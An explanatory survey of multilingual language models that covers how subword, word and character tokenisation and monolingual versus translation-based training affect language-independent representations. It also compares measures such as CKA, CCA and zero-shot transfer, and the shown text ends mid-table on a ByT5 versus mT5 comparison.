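# How tokenisation and training objective shape whether multilingual models learn language-independent representations

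## How a multilingual model turns text into internal representations

A multilingual language model is a neural network that learns from text in many languages and processes all of them with the same parameters. It represents text as vectors, which are lists of numbers. If an English sentence and its Spanish translation produce nearly the same vectors, the model has a language-independent representation of that sentence, one that depends on its meaning and not its language. Such representations are also called language-neutral, language-agnostic or interlingual. A model can instead represent each language separately, despite using the same parameters for all of them. In *A Primer on Pretrained Multilingual Language Models*, Doddapaneni, Ramesh and colleagues (2021) give similar vectors for similar sentences across languages as the aim of building multilingual models. They concluded from the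 studies they surveyed that the models of the time had not achieved this.

Whether a multilingual model learns language-independent representations may depend on how a program splits text into units (tokens) before the network reads it, and on the training task, especially whether training uses translations.

### From text to prediction

Before a multilingual model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, the units that the model reads. A token can be a word, a subword, a character or a byte. Most multilingual models use subwords, which are frequent character sequences, usually longer than a character and no longer than a word. For example, a subword tokeniser might cut the English sentence "You can leave." into four tokens ("You", "can", "leave" and the full stop) and a Spanish translation, "Puedes irte.", into five ("Puede", "s", "ir", "te" and the full stop).

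Each token has a number in the model's vocabulary, a fixed list that all the languages normally share. The full stop has the same number in both sentences. "Leave" and "ir" have different numbers, and nothing in the numbers links the two.

The model then looks up a vector for each token. BERT, the 2018 Google model on which much of the later work builds, adds a vector for the token's position and another for the segment of text it belongs to (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). The token "leave" starts from the same token vector whether it means "depart" or "time off work".

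Each layer adds context by taking in one vector per token and outputting a new vector for each. In a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, a layer first applies attention, which computes for each token a weighted combination of the vectors in the sentence, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. A small network then transforms each result separately. After the first layer, the vector for "leave" already contains some information about "You" and "can", and each further layer mixes in more. Lower layers are near the input and higher layers are near the output. Multilingual BERT has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers.

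During training the top layer feeds a prediction. For position $i$, with top-layer vector $u_i$, the model gives each vocabulary entry $j$ the probability

$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{\exp(w_j \cdot u_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{V} \exp(w_k \cdot u_i)}$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $w_j$ is a vector that the model learns for entry $j$. Training adjusts the parameters so as to reduce $-\log p$ for the correct token. The correct token in a Spanish sentence is usually a Spanish one, so the top-layer vector has to carry some trace of the language, or the model could not choose between "ir" and "leave".

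Many uses need one vector for a whole sentence, commonly made by averaging the token vectors or taking the vector of a special marker at the start of the text. Devlin and colleagues warn that the marker's vector is not a meaningful summary until the model has had further training on a task. *Multilingual Models*, from the documentation for the Sentence Transformers software library, gives examples of similarity scores between sentence vectors, on a scale where a sentence scores 1 with itself. With one encoder, "Hello World" and "Hola mundo" score 0.888, while "Hello World" and "Bye, Moon!" score 0.456.

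### Masked and autoregressive training

A masked model learns to predict hidden tokens from the context on both sides. Given "You ___ leave.", it can use both "You" and "leave" to predict "can". Devlin and colleagues select 15% of the tokens for prediction. They replace most of these with a gap marker, but because the marker never appears in later use, they swap 10% of the selected tokens for random ones and leave another 10% unchanged. The model outputs a probability for each possible token. For "Hello I'm a ___ model", an example from Hugging Face's documentation page for multilingual BERT, *BERT multilingual base model (cased)*, the top predictions are "model" at 10% and "world" and "data" at about 5% each.

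An autoregressive model learns to predict the next token from the tokens before it. In an example from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the model is given "The boy ate the" and has to predict "apple". To hide "apple" from the model, the software sets the attention scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. Such a model can write text one token at a time. Masked models cannot easily do this and serve mainly as encoders, which turn text into vectors for other uses.

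In 2021, Doddapaneni and colleagues described autoregressive training only for completeness, because masked models had displaced it for language understanding. By 2025, autoregressive models had overtaken masked ones. *Seq vs Seq* (2025), which compares matched pairs of the two types, attributes the decline of masked encoders to their difficulty in generating text. "Large language model" now usually means an autoregressive model, a usage that *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) dates to the spread of ChatGPT from the end of 2022. Much of the evidence on tokenisation and translation data still comes from encoders of 2018 to 2020, and it may not hold for current models.

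### Training with and without translations

A monolingual objective is a training task in which each example is in one language, although the model may see a hundred languages in total. It might fill gaps in an English article about volcanoes and then in a Spanish article about football. The training examples never indicate that two sentences have the same meaning.

A cross-lingual objective supplies that link, normally through parallel text (sentences paired with their translations), such as film subtitles or United Nations documents. A model might read "You can ___. Puedes irte." and use "irte" to help fill the English gap. It might also learn to translate the Spanish into English.

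Four encoders appear again and again in this research.

Google trained multilingual BERT (mBERT) on the Wikipedias of 104 languages, using a shared vocabulary of 110,000 tokens and only monolingual objectives. The model was trained to fill in missing tokens and to predict whether one sentence followed another in the original text.

XLM-R also uses a monolingual objective. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues at Facebook trained it to fill in missing tokens in more than two terabytes of web text in 100 languages (*Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, 2019). It has a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens and comes in 12-layer and 24-layer versions.

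In *Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining*, Lample and Conneau (2019) trained XLM on 15 languages by alternating between ordinary gap-filling and gap-filling in pairs of translated sentences. They also trained XLM models without parallel text, so the name alone does not show which objective was used for a given result.

In *Massively Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer and Beyond*, Artetxe and Schwenk (2018) trained LASER only on translation, using 223 million sentence pairs covering 93 languages. LASER has an older design than the other three models, a recurrent network that processes a sentence token by token in both directions and has no attention layers. The encoder converts each sentence into a single vector of 1,024 numbers, and a second network generates the translation from that vector. Artetxe and Schwenk discarded the second network after training.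 They gave the encoder no information about the input language, hoping this would push it towards language-independent vectors.

These encoders differ in architecture, size, training data and number of languages as well as in objective, so a difference between LASER and mBERT might come from any of these.

### Zero-shot transfer and the transfer gap

In zero-shot transfer, researchers train a model on a task in one language and test it in another, with no task examples in the second. The usual test is XNLI (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018), which covers 15 languages. Each item is a pair of sentences, and the model must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "You can leave" follows from "You don't have to stay there". The three answers are equally common, so guessing scores one third. Word cues can raise a score well above that.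 "No" and "never" tend to signal contradiction, and Conneau and colleagues cite an earlier result of 53% for a system that saw only one sentence of each pair.

The team collected 7,500 sentence pairs in English, had professional translators translate them into the other 14 languages, and reused the English labels. This makes scores comparable across languages, as long as translation preserves the relation between the sentences. To check that it does, two bilingual annotators labelled a sample from scratch. They matched the agreed English label on 85% of the English items and 83% of the French ones.

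In a transfer test, researchers add a small classifier to a trained encoder, train on English pairs, and then test on Spanish pairs. The classifier has learned only which regions of the vector space correspond to which answers for English. It gives a Spanish pair the same answer as the English original if the encoder places both in the same part of the space, but otherwise it has no basis for an answer.

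The transfer gap is a model's score in the language used for task training minus its score in another language. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues report the scores for the first three encoders below, and Artetxe and Schwenk report those for LASER. Each score is the percentage of correct answers after task training in English.

| Encoder | Objective | English | Spanish | Gap | Swahili | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
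| mBERT | monolingual | 82.1 | 74.3 | 7.8 | 50.4 | 31.7 |
| XLM | both | 85.0 | 78.9 | 6.1 | 68.4 | 16.6 |
| XLM-R, 24 layers | monolingual | 89.1 | 85.1 | 4.0 | 73.9 | 15.2 |
| LASER | cross-lingual | 73.9 | 72.9 | 1.0 | 62.2 | 11.7 |

LASER has the smallest gaps but also the lowest English score, and XLM-R gets the most Spanish and Swahili items right. A small gap can therefore mean either that a model transfers its ability well or that it had less ability to lose. LASER's low score may be partly due to how it was tested, because Artetxe and Schwenk kept the encoder fixed and trained only the classifier, whereas the other teams adjusted the whole network for the task. The first three rows are also not strictly zero-shot, because researchers used labelled examples in the target languages to choose which trained version of the model to report. mBERT's Swahili score of 50.4% is no better than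 word cues alone can achieve in English.

### Fake-English

Spanish and English share many tokens, including names, numbers and words such as "animal". They also have similar word order. When transfer from English to Spanish works well, either similarity could be the reason. No choice of natural languages cleanly separates the two, because related languages tend to be alike in both ways.

K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, created an artificial language called Fake-English by shifting the code of every character in English Wikipedia by the same large amount. Each letter became a symbol that appeared in no other text in their data. "You can leave." becomes a string of unfamiliar symbols of the same length, and both e's in "leave" become the same symbol. Word order, grammar and word frequencies stay the same. The model receives only vocabulary numbers,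 not character codes, so it cannot undo the shift by arithmetic.

The researchers then trained one small BERT on English and Spanish and another on Fake-English and Spanish, and compared how well each transferred to Spanish. On XNLI the first scored 72.3% and the second 70.9%, so the shared tokens contributed 1.4 points for that pair of languages. Other researchers have since made Fake-English for the same purpose by swapping whole tokens instead of characters.

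### Two claims

The first claim is that subword tokens favour language-independent representations more than words or characters do. The second is that cross-lingual objectives keep a model's higher layers more language-independent than monolingual objectives do. The second claim comes largely from Choenni and Shutova (2020). In *What does it mean to be language-agnostic?*, they trained small classifiers to predict grammatical traits of a language, such as its word order, from the vectors of the four encoders above. The classifiers could recover these traits from every layer of mBERT and XLM-R, while in LASER and XLM the traits were concentrated in the lower layers. They concluded that cross-lingual training helps a model develop a common representation, while monolingual training leaves each language in its own region of the vector space.

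Both claims are relevant to whether a model can apply what it learns in one language to others. Most labelled training data is in English, and Conneau, Lample and colleagues built XNLI because they thought collecting such data for every language was unrealistic. A model with language-independent representations could learn a task from English examples and perform it in Swahili. A model that represents each language separately would also need Swahili examples, and for many languages nobody has collected any.

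## What counts as a language-independent representation, and how it is measured

The claim that a model represents its languages alike can mean at least four things, and it can be true in one sense and false in another.

### Four properties and their tests

A model may give translations nearby vectors, so that the vector for "You can leave." is closer to the vector for "Puedes irte." than to that of any other Spanish sentence. The usual test is cosine retrieval. The cosine of two vectors depends only on the angle between them, and is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For each sentence in one language, researchers find the sentence with the highest cosine among a few thousand in the other language, and count how often it is the translation.

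Two languages may also share a geometry without their representations being close together. The distances between Spanish sentences then match those between their English translations, but the whole Spanish set may be shifted or rotated relative to the English one. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) measure this shared geometry.

A stricter requirement is that the vectors contain no information about the language. Researchers test this with a probe, a small classifier trained on a frozen model's vectors to predict the language, or one of its grammatical traits, as in Choenni and Shutova's work. If the probe does no better than chance, that kind of classifier can't detect the language, though another kind might.

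Finally, zero-shot transfer tests whether a skill learned in one language works in another. The score depends on the classifier as well as the vectors. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, point out that researchers stop task training when accuracy falls on held-out examples in the training language. By then the classifier may have adapted too closely to that language, which would partly explain a low score in others.

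### CCA and CKA

Both measures compare two tables of numbers, $X$ and $Y$. Each row of $X$ is the vector for a sentence in one language, and the same row of $Y$ is the vector for its translation. Both measures first subtract the mean of each column, so adding the same vector to every row of one table does not change either score.

CCA finds a weighted sum of the columns of $X$ and a weighted sum of the columns of $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible across the sentences. It then finds a further pair, uncorrelated with those before it, and so on. The score is usually the average correlation:

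$$\rho_i = \max_{w_X^i,\; w_Y^i} \mathrm{corr}(X w_X^i,\; Y w_Y^i), \qquad \mathrm{CCA}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \rho_i$$

Here $p$ is the number of coordinates. A score of 1 means that a linear formula converts one language's vectors exactly into the other's. Two common variants are SVCCA, which first discards the directions in which the vectors vary least, and PWCCA, which gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of $X$.

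CCA is uninformative when there are too few sentences. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that CCA, like any measure that ignores all invertible linear changes, gives almost any two sets of vectors the same score once the vectors have at least as many coordinates as there are sentences. For mBERT, whose vectors have 768 coordinates, a comparison on 700 sentences would be meaningless.

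They proposed CKA instead. It takes the dot product of every pair of sentences within each language, which gives two tables of similarities, and measures how well the tables agree. With the column means already subtracted, this comes to

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert_F \; \lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating one language's vectors, or scaling them all by the same factor, leaves it unchanged, but stretching them in one direction does not.

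### A worked example

Suppose a model represents three sentences in language A as vectors with two coordinates. The vector for each sentence's translation in language B is the original vector plus (10, 0).

| Sentence | Language A | Language B | Language B minus its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (12, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 2) | (10, 2) | (0, 2) |
| 3 | (−2, −2) | (8, −2) | (−2, −2) |

Cosine retrieval from B to A matches only one of the three sentences correctly. All the B vectors point roughly to the right, so (2, 0) is the best match for each of them. For example, (10, 2) has a cosine of 0.98 with (2, 0) but only 0.20 with its correct translation, (0, 2). Retrieval from A to B matches all three correctly, so a retrieval score should be reported with its direction.

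CCA and CKA both give 1, because the two languages' representations differ only by a shift. The CCA score is uninformative here, since with three sentences and two coordinates, any three points not on a line would score 1. Swapping the translations of sentences 1 and 3 would leave CCA at 1 but lower CKA to 0.70.

A skill can transfer from language A to language B even when a linear classifier can tell the two languages apart perfectly. In this example, the language is B whenever the first coordinate is above 5, and whether a skill transfers depends on which coordinate it uses. A classifier that learned in A to pick out sentence 1 by a first coordinate above 1 would pick out every sentence in B. A classifier that learned in A to pick out sentence 2 by a second coordinate above 1 would work perfectly in B.

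Centring subtracts from each vector the mean of its own language, which is (0, 0) for A and (10, 0) for B. The two sets become identical, retrieval is perfect in both directions, and the language classifier is at chance because every point now occurs once in each language.

Centring removes a shift but not a rotation. If B were instead A rotated by 90 degrees, its vectors would be (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (2, −2). Their mean is already zero, so centring would not change them. CCA and CKA would still be 1, but retrieval would not find a single correct match.

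### Centring in mBERT and XLM-R

Libovický and colleagues tested whether real models resemble the shifted example. They estimated each language's mean vector from its Wikipedia sentences and subtracted it from that language's vectors. The resemblance was almost exact for an older type of representation, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context and aligns the vectors across languages with bilingual dictionaries. A linear classifier identified which of 44 languages a sentence was in with 99.5% accuracy before the subtraction and 2.3% afterwards, which is chance level.

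mBERT behaved differently. At its best layer, a classifier that had to choose among 73 languages was right 96.0% of the time before centring and 85.3% afterwards, when guessing would give about 1.4%. For XLM-R the figures were 95.0% and 84.6%. A constant shift explains only a small part of what marks a vector as Spanish or Hindi in these models.

Centring still improved retrieval. On 3,000 sentences in six languages, it raised average accuracy over all 30 ordered language pairs from 77.6% to 83.8% for mBERT and from 88.3% to 92.3% for XLM-R. Fitting a linear map into the space of English vectors, using 500 to 3,000 translated pairs per language, raised accuracy to 98.3% and 99.6% respectively. The linear map did much better than centring, which only shifts the vectors, so the languages seem to differ by some rotation or stretching as well. After centring, XLM-R's vectors for most translations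 are close together, but the language is still easy to identify from them.

Retrieval is a coarse test because most of the 3,000 candidates are unrelated to the query sentence. Libovický and colleagues also checked whether the cosine between an English sentence and its machine translation into German predicted how much correction the translation needed. After centring, the correlation was 0.005 for mBERT and 0.001 for XLM-R. A small network trained on the same vectors reached 0.42 and 0.43, so the vectors contained information about translation quality that the cosine did not capture.

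Centring also requires knowing each sentence's language in advance. Results that use it show what a researcher can extract from the vectors, but the model itself may not process the languages interchangeably.

### Language-sensitive and language-neutral directions

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, studied where XLM-R encodes the differences between languages in its representation space. For each of 88 languages, they took 262,000 token vectors and computed the mean and the directions in which the vectors varied most. Typically, 335 of the 768 directions covered most of the variation.

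They then altered the vectors inside the model and checked how well it still predicted hidden tokens. Predictions worsened only slightly when they removed everything outside a language's own directions, but greatly when they replaced both the mean and the directions with those of another language. When they kept the original mean and replaced only the directions, predictions worsened moderately in the middle layers. The directions were also similar across languages. In layers 6 to 11, the average difference between two languages was smaller than a rotation of five degrees would produce. In the deeper layers, the languages differed mainly in their means. This is compatible with the 85% accuracy that remained after centring, since small differences spread over hundreds of coordinates may be enough for a classifier.

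Chang and colleagues call a direction language-sensitive if it separates languages, like the first coordinate in the worked example. These directions affect what the model outputs. When the researchers moved the vectors from one language's mean to another's and kept only the second language's directions, the share of predicted tokens in the second language rose from 10% to 47%. Other directions are language-neutral, like the second coordinate in the example. Nouns, verbs and adjectives form separate clusters along some of these directions whatever the language, although the model never receives word classes as input.

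The paper concludes that the languages do not directly share one space, and that a shared structure appears only after projection onto particular directions. The evidence comes from one model, and 52 of the 88 languages are Indo-European, which may make the languages look more alike than they would in a wider sample.

Foroutan, Banaei and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language-neutral Sub-networks in Multilingual Language Models*, looked for sharing between languages in mBERT's parameters instead of its vectors. For each language and task, they repeatedly trained the model and removed the smallest weights until they had a sub-network with half the weights, then compared these sub-networks across languages. The overlap was well above the 33% expected by chance. It was highest for recognising names, but on that task no other language's sub-network performed as well as the target language's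 own, even after retraining on target-language data. On XNLI, the overlap was lower, but the English and French sub-networks worked for every language tested. Overlap in parameters is therefore only a rough guide to whether a skill transfers.

### The case against CCA and CKA

Del and Fishel (2022), in *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited*, argue that CCA and CKA are suited to comparing separate networks rather than languages within one multilingual model. Coordinate 5 in one network has no connection with coordinate 5 in another, so a measure that compares them should ignore rotation. But a classifier trained on English in a multilingual model has a weight for each coordinate, so it works on French only if those coordinates behave the same way for French. CCA and CKA give the rotated version of language B the maximum similarity score, even though such a classifier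 would fail on it.

They also found that a near-zero CKA does not prove that a model keeps its languages apart. They trained three versions of XLM-R from scratch on English, French, Estonian and Bulgarian, changing only where the network rescales its vectors. On XNLI, after training on the task in English, all three scored 72% in French and between 70% and 72% in Bulgarian. In one version, CKA between languages dropped to around zero in layers 6 to 12, and it did so again in a second training run from a different random start. Yet in those layers, more than half of the English sentences had their French translation as nearest neighbour among 10,000 candidates, and the two CCA variants gave scores of 0.5 to 0.8.

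Their alternative, average neuron-wise correlation (ANC), compares each coordinate only with itself:

$$\mathrm{ANC}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \left|\mathrm{corr}(x_i, y_i)\right|$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the $i$-th columns of $X$ and $Y$. In the worked example ANC is 1 for the shifted language B and 0.5 for the rotated one. It still ignores shifts, so an ANC of 1 does not guarantee transfer either.

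Studies of mBERT have reached opposite conclusions depending on the measure they used. Singh and colleagues (2019), using PWCCA, reported that its representations of different languages become less similar in deeper layers. In *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs* (2021), Del and Fishel found that SVCCA or CKA reversed the pattern. Foroutan and colleagues found the same reversal with SVCCA, and attribute it to PWCCA, unlike SVCCA, changing when the vectors rotate. The method of turning token vectors into a sentence vector matters too. Singh and colleagues used the vector of the special marker at the start of the text, while later studies that found growing similarity averaged over the tokens.

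A high CKA also does not require a multilingual model. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares models that each learned a single language and reports a CKA of 0.82 between English and German and 0.64 between Chinese and Arabic, above a baseline of shuffled sentence pairs in every case. The baseline is important because unrelated data can score well. In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) trained a language model to match recordings of human brain activity and raised its CKA with them from 0.10 to 0.34, but training on recordings shuffled across sentences still gave up to 0.31.

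Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, separated shared geometry from shared coordinates by training small autoregressive models on two artificial languages with the same abstract grammar but different symbols and surface rules. Translations came to have similar geometry in the middle layers. However, a probe trained to read an abstract feature in one language failed on the other, no matter how much data the model had seen, unless some of the model's training sentences mixed the two languages. Transfer may be easier with natural text, since K and colleagues' Fake-English model transferred well to Spanish with no shared tokens.

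### Which measures track transfer

Two recent studies checked the measures against actual transfer, in different kinds of model, and CKA did poorly in both.

Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, carried out 816 transfer runs with three masked models for African languages. Within each model and task, they computed the rank correlation between the language pairs' similarity and their transfer scores. The correlation averaged 0.40 for cosine retrieval, 0.41 for the cosine gap (the average cosine between translations minus the average over all sentence pairs) and 0.10 for CKA. Müller and colleagues had earlier found that CKA did track the transfer gap in mBERT, so the result may depend on the model or the languages.

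Comparisons between models need particular care. For name recognition, Idris and colleagues found correlations of 0.37 to 0.60 between cosine gap and transfer within each model, but −0.18 when they pooled the three models. The model with the largest average gap had the worst transfer.

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, compared measures across 21 autoregressive models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. Average transfer over five tasks had a correlation of 0.14 with CKA, 0.84 with ANC and 0.90 with interlingual local overlap (ILO), which is based on how often a token's five nearest neighbours come from other languages. Only ILO's correlation also held within families of related models. CKA did poorly partly because vectors in these models point in nearly the same direction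 whatever they represent, with average cosines between random pairs of 0.86 to 0.99. OPT 6.7B, trained almost entirely on English, had a CKA of 0.58, close to the 0.63 of Qwen3 8B, a multilingual model with much better transfer.

The study's probes give the clearest evidence that a model can transfer well while its representations still encode which language the input is in. In the layers with the most sharing, the directions of greatest variation carried no information about the language, but a probe on the remaining directions identified it with 96% to 99% accuracy. This was true of the two model families with the best transfer. The study did not include masked encoders such as mBERT, so its ranking of the measures may not apply to them.

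*Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Al Ali, Hämmerl et al., 2026) tested 27 combinations of measure and sentence vector on current autoregressive models in 44 languages. The best combination for each model had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.97 with reading comprehension across languages, but which combination was best varied from model to model. The paper measured how well a model performs in each language when given examples in that language, not zero-shot transfer.

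A probe can transfer poorly because it does not work even on the language it was trained on. Rahbar trained probes to recognise correct verb agreement in 17 languages and tested each on the other 16. Transfer fell as languages became less alike, with a correlation of −0.66. But the Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic probes did no better than guessing on their own languages, so they had learned nothing that could transfer. Without those four languages the correlation was −0.47, although excluding them also removed some of the most distant pairs.

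### What each result can support

A result supports a claim about the property it tests, and a claim about another property needs its own evidence.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| High cosine retrieval | Translations lie close together, in the stated direction | Whether fine differences in meaning survive, and whether the language is detectable |
| High retrieval only after centring | Translations lie close together apart from a shift | Whether the model works without being given the language |
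| CCA or CKA well above a shuffled baseline | The languages arrange their sentences in similar ways | Whether they use the same coordinates, and whether skills transfer |
| Low CKA | Little by itself | Whether translations are close and skills transfer |
| A probe that names the language or its grammar | The vectors contain that information | Whether it gets in the way of transfer |
| Good zero-shot transfer, from a classifier that works in its own language | That skill carries over between those languages | Whether other skills do, and whether the vectors are the same |

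## Words, subwords and characters as units

To test whether subwords favour language-independent representations more than words or characters do, researchers need models that differ only in their units. Each unit also has drawbacks unrelated to sharing between languages. Models with a word vocabulary usually replace every word outside it with the same "unknown" token. Characters and bytes avoid this problem but make the input longer. In *ByT5*, Xue, Barua and colleagues (2021) found that the subwords of mT5, a multilingual Google model, average 4.1 bytes on its training text. Attention compares every position with every other, so an input four times as long needs about sixteen times as many comparisons.

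### Learning a subword vocabulary

Byte-pair merging starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often. It assumes that characters which often occur together belong in the same token, as Vemula and Krishnamurthy (2026) explain in *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?*

Suppose a corpus contains the English words "liberty" (three times) and "city" (twice), and the Spanish words "libertad" (three times) and "ciudad" (twice). The tokeniser first splits every word into letters, giving 11 different tokens. The pair "l" and "i" occurs six times, three times in each language. Four other pairs also occur six times, and in this example the tokeniser breaks ties by choosing the leftmost pair.

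| Merge | Pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | l + i | 6 | li |
| 2 | li + b | 6 | lib |
| 3 | lib + e | 6 | libe |
| 4 | libe + r | 6 | liber |
| 5 | liber + t | 6 | libert |
| 6 | a + d | 5 | ad |
| 7 | c + i | 4 | ci |

The vocabulary now has 18 entries, and the tokeniser splits the four words as libert·y, ci·t·y, libert·ad and ci·u·d·ad. The English and Spanish words share "libert" and "ci", although the procedure ignores which language a word comes from. The tokeniser can also split words that are not in the corpus. For example, "liberal", which is spelled the same in both languages, becomes liber·a·l.

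A larger vocabulary can reduce the overlap. Two more merges would join "libert" to "y" and to "ad", since each of those pairs occurs three times. "Liberty" and "libertad" would then each be a single token, and the two words would no longer share a subword.

mBERT's tokeniser uses WordPiece, which also merges pairs but ranks them by a different score. A third method, Unigram, starts from a large set of candidate pieces and discards the least useful ones. All three rely on frequency and not on meaning, so they can hide the connection between related words. Clark, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *CANINE*, give an example from Swahili. mBERT's tokeniser cuts *milikiwa* ("own") into milik·iwa, but *ikimilikiwa* ("to be owned") into iki·mi·iki·wa. The two forms have no token in common.

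### One word cut four ways

| Unit | English | Spanish | Tokens in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | liberty | libertad | none |
| Subword | libert·y | libert·ad | libert |
| Character | l·i·b·e·r·t·y | l·i·b·e·r·t·a·d | l, i, b, e, r, t |
| Byte | 108·105·98·101·114·116·121 | 108·105·98·101·114·116·97·100 | 108, 105, 98, 101, 114, 116 |

The subwords come from the seven merges above. Smaller units give more overlap here, but each shared unit carries less meaning. The token "libert" relates to the same idea in both languages, whereas "t" occurs in thousands of unrelated words.

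Characters and bytes match one to one in this example because the words contain only unaccented Latin letters. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, the "ó" in Spanish "nación" takes two bytes and a Chinese character usually takes three. Russian "метро" ("metro") has five characters and ten bytes, none of which appear in the English word.

### The language trees of Singh and colleagues

The claim about subwords is often credited to *BERT is Not an Interlingua and the Bias of Tokenization* (Singh, McCann and colleagues, 2019). They studied whether one existing model, the 12-layer version of mBERT that ignores capital letters, represents all its languages in a common space. They did not compare models with different tokenisers.

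They started with the 15 languages of XNLI and dropped Thai, which this version of mBERT does not support. They used Google Translate to translate the first 15,000 examples into 14 more languages, for a total of 28. At each layer, they used PWCCA to compare the vector of the special marker at the start of each example across languages. CCA is meaningless on small samples, but 15,000 examples are enough for vectors with 768 coordinates.

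mBERT's representations of English and each of five other languages were most similar near the input. Similarity fell with depth, then rose in the final layer. The researchers saw the same decline after training the model on XNLI. They concluded that mBERT separates its languages more and more as it processes text. Studies using other methods found the opposite trend.

Singh and colleagues then built a family tree of the 28 languages from the similarity scores. They started with each language on its own and repeatedly joined the two groups whose members were most similar on average. The tree from layer 6 closely resembled the one linguists have drawn. The North Germanic and West Germanic languages each formed a group before the two groups merged. English fell between the Germanic and the Romance languages. Azerbaijani, Turkish, Kazakh and Uzbek formed one group in layers 6 to 12, although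 they use different scripts. The trees from layers 1 to 5 often left Kazakh, which is written in Cyrillic, out of this group.

The researchers also compared units without using a neural network. They split the same 15,000 examples into mBERT's subwords, into words at the spaces, and into characters. For each method, they counted the tokens that each pair of languages shared and built a tree from the counts. The subword tree came closest to the real language families, though it was less accurate than the tree from mBERT's layer 6. It also almost exactly matched the trees from mBERT's earliest layers. The word tree put the Romance and Germanic languages on entirely separate branches, and the character tree grouped all the languages in Latin script together, regardless of family.

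Singh and colleagues concluded that subwords give a model a strong bias towards the relationships between languages. This does not mean that subwords make representations language-independent, because a model that represented every language alike would give all pairs the same similarity, and no family tree would emerge. If anything, the result suggests that a model can use subword overlap from the outset to identify which languages are related. This is a conjecture about training, because they trained no model on words or characters.

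### The comparison by K and colleagues

K and colleagues paired Fake-English with Spanish, Hindi or Russian and trained separate small BERTs on each pair using characters, subwords and the 100,000 most frequent words. They measured zero-shot transfer from Fake-English on XNLI and on name recognition, which they scored with F1, a measure that combines the share of names a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. The table shows averages over the three language pairs, with each gap rounded separately.

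| Task | Unit | Fake-English | Other language | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI (accuracy) | characters | 73.9 | 60.6 | 13.3 |
| XNLI (accuracy) | subwords | 80.3 | 68.2 | 12.1 |
| XNLI (accuracy) | words | 79.8 | 66.6 | 13.3 |
| Names (F1) | characters | 78.5 | 55.7 | 22.8 |
| Names (F1) | subwords | 80.3 | 60.0 | 20.2 |
| Names (F1) | words | 74.6 | 53.5 | 21.1 |

Subwords score highest in the other language on both tasks and have the smallest average gaps. On XNLI they beat characters by 7.6 points in the other language, but 6.4 of those points also appear in Fake-English and only 1.2 come from a smaller gap. Subwords mainly make the model better at the task, and that improvement carries over to the other language.

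A difference of 1.2 points may also be due to chance. When K and colleagues varied the number of attention heads in a Fake-English and Russian model, the XNLI gap ranged from 12.2 to 15.5 with no clear trend. However, subwords had the smallest XNLI gap for all three languages, though for names the word model had the smallest gap in Hindi.

K and colleagues describe the result for words in two ways. In the introduction, they write that both characters and words do "significantly worse" than subwords. In the results section, they write that words and subwords have similar cross-lingual performance, which they define as the gap, and that both beat characters. The first description fits the name scores, where words do worst in the other language. The second fits the XNLI accuracy scores, where words come close to subwords. Neither fits the average XNLI gap, which is the same for words and characters.

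The design may also have put characters at a disadvantage. Real English and Spanish share nearly the whole alphabet, which could help a character model, but Fake-English shares no tokens with the other language, whatever the unit. The experiment therefore tests whether subwords help for reasons other than overlap. K and colleagues suggest that subwords and words carry more information than characters, and that this makes similarities between languages easier to learn. They measured only task scores, so this explanation remains untested.

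Later papers cite the result without the qualifications. In *A Study of Cross-Lingual Ability and Language-specific Information in Multilingual BERT*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2020) write that subword tokenisation contributes to cross-lingual ability compared with characters or words, but they leave out the size of the gaps and the two accounts of the word result. Their own experiments add no evidence on this point, because they tokenised all their text with mBERT's subword vocabulary to keep tokenisation from affecting the results.

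### Character and byte models

Xue and colleagues compared subwords with bytes in much larger models than K and colleagues'. They built ByT5, a byte-level counterpart of the subword model mT5, in five sizes, each with the same number of parameters as the corresponding mT5 model. Both models learn to fill in missing stretches of text in over 100 languages, without using translations. The table shows their zero-shot scores after task training in English only.

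| Size | XNLI, mT5 | XNLI, ByT5 | Names, mT5 | Names, ByT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (300 million parameters) | 67.5 | 69.1 | 50.5 | 57.6 |
| Base (582 million) | 75.4 | 75.4 | 55.7 | 62.0 |
| Large (1.23 billion) | 81.1 | 79.7 | 58.5 | 62.9 |
| XL (3.74 billion) | 82.9 | 82.2 | 65.5 | 61.6 |
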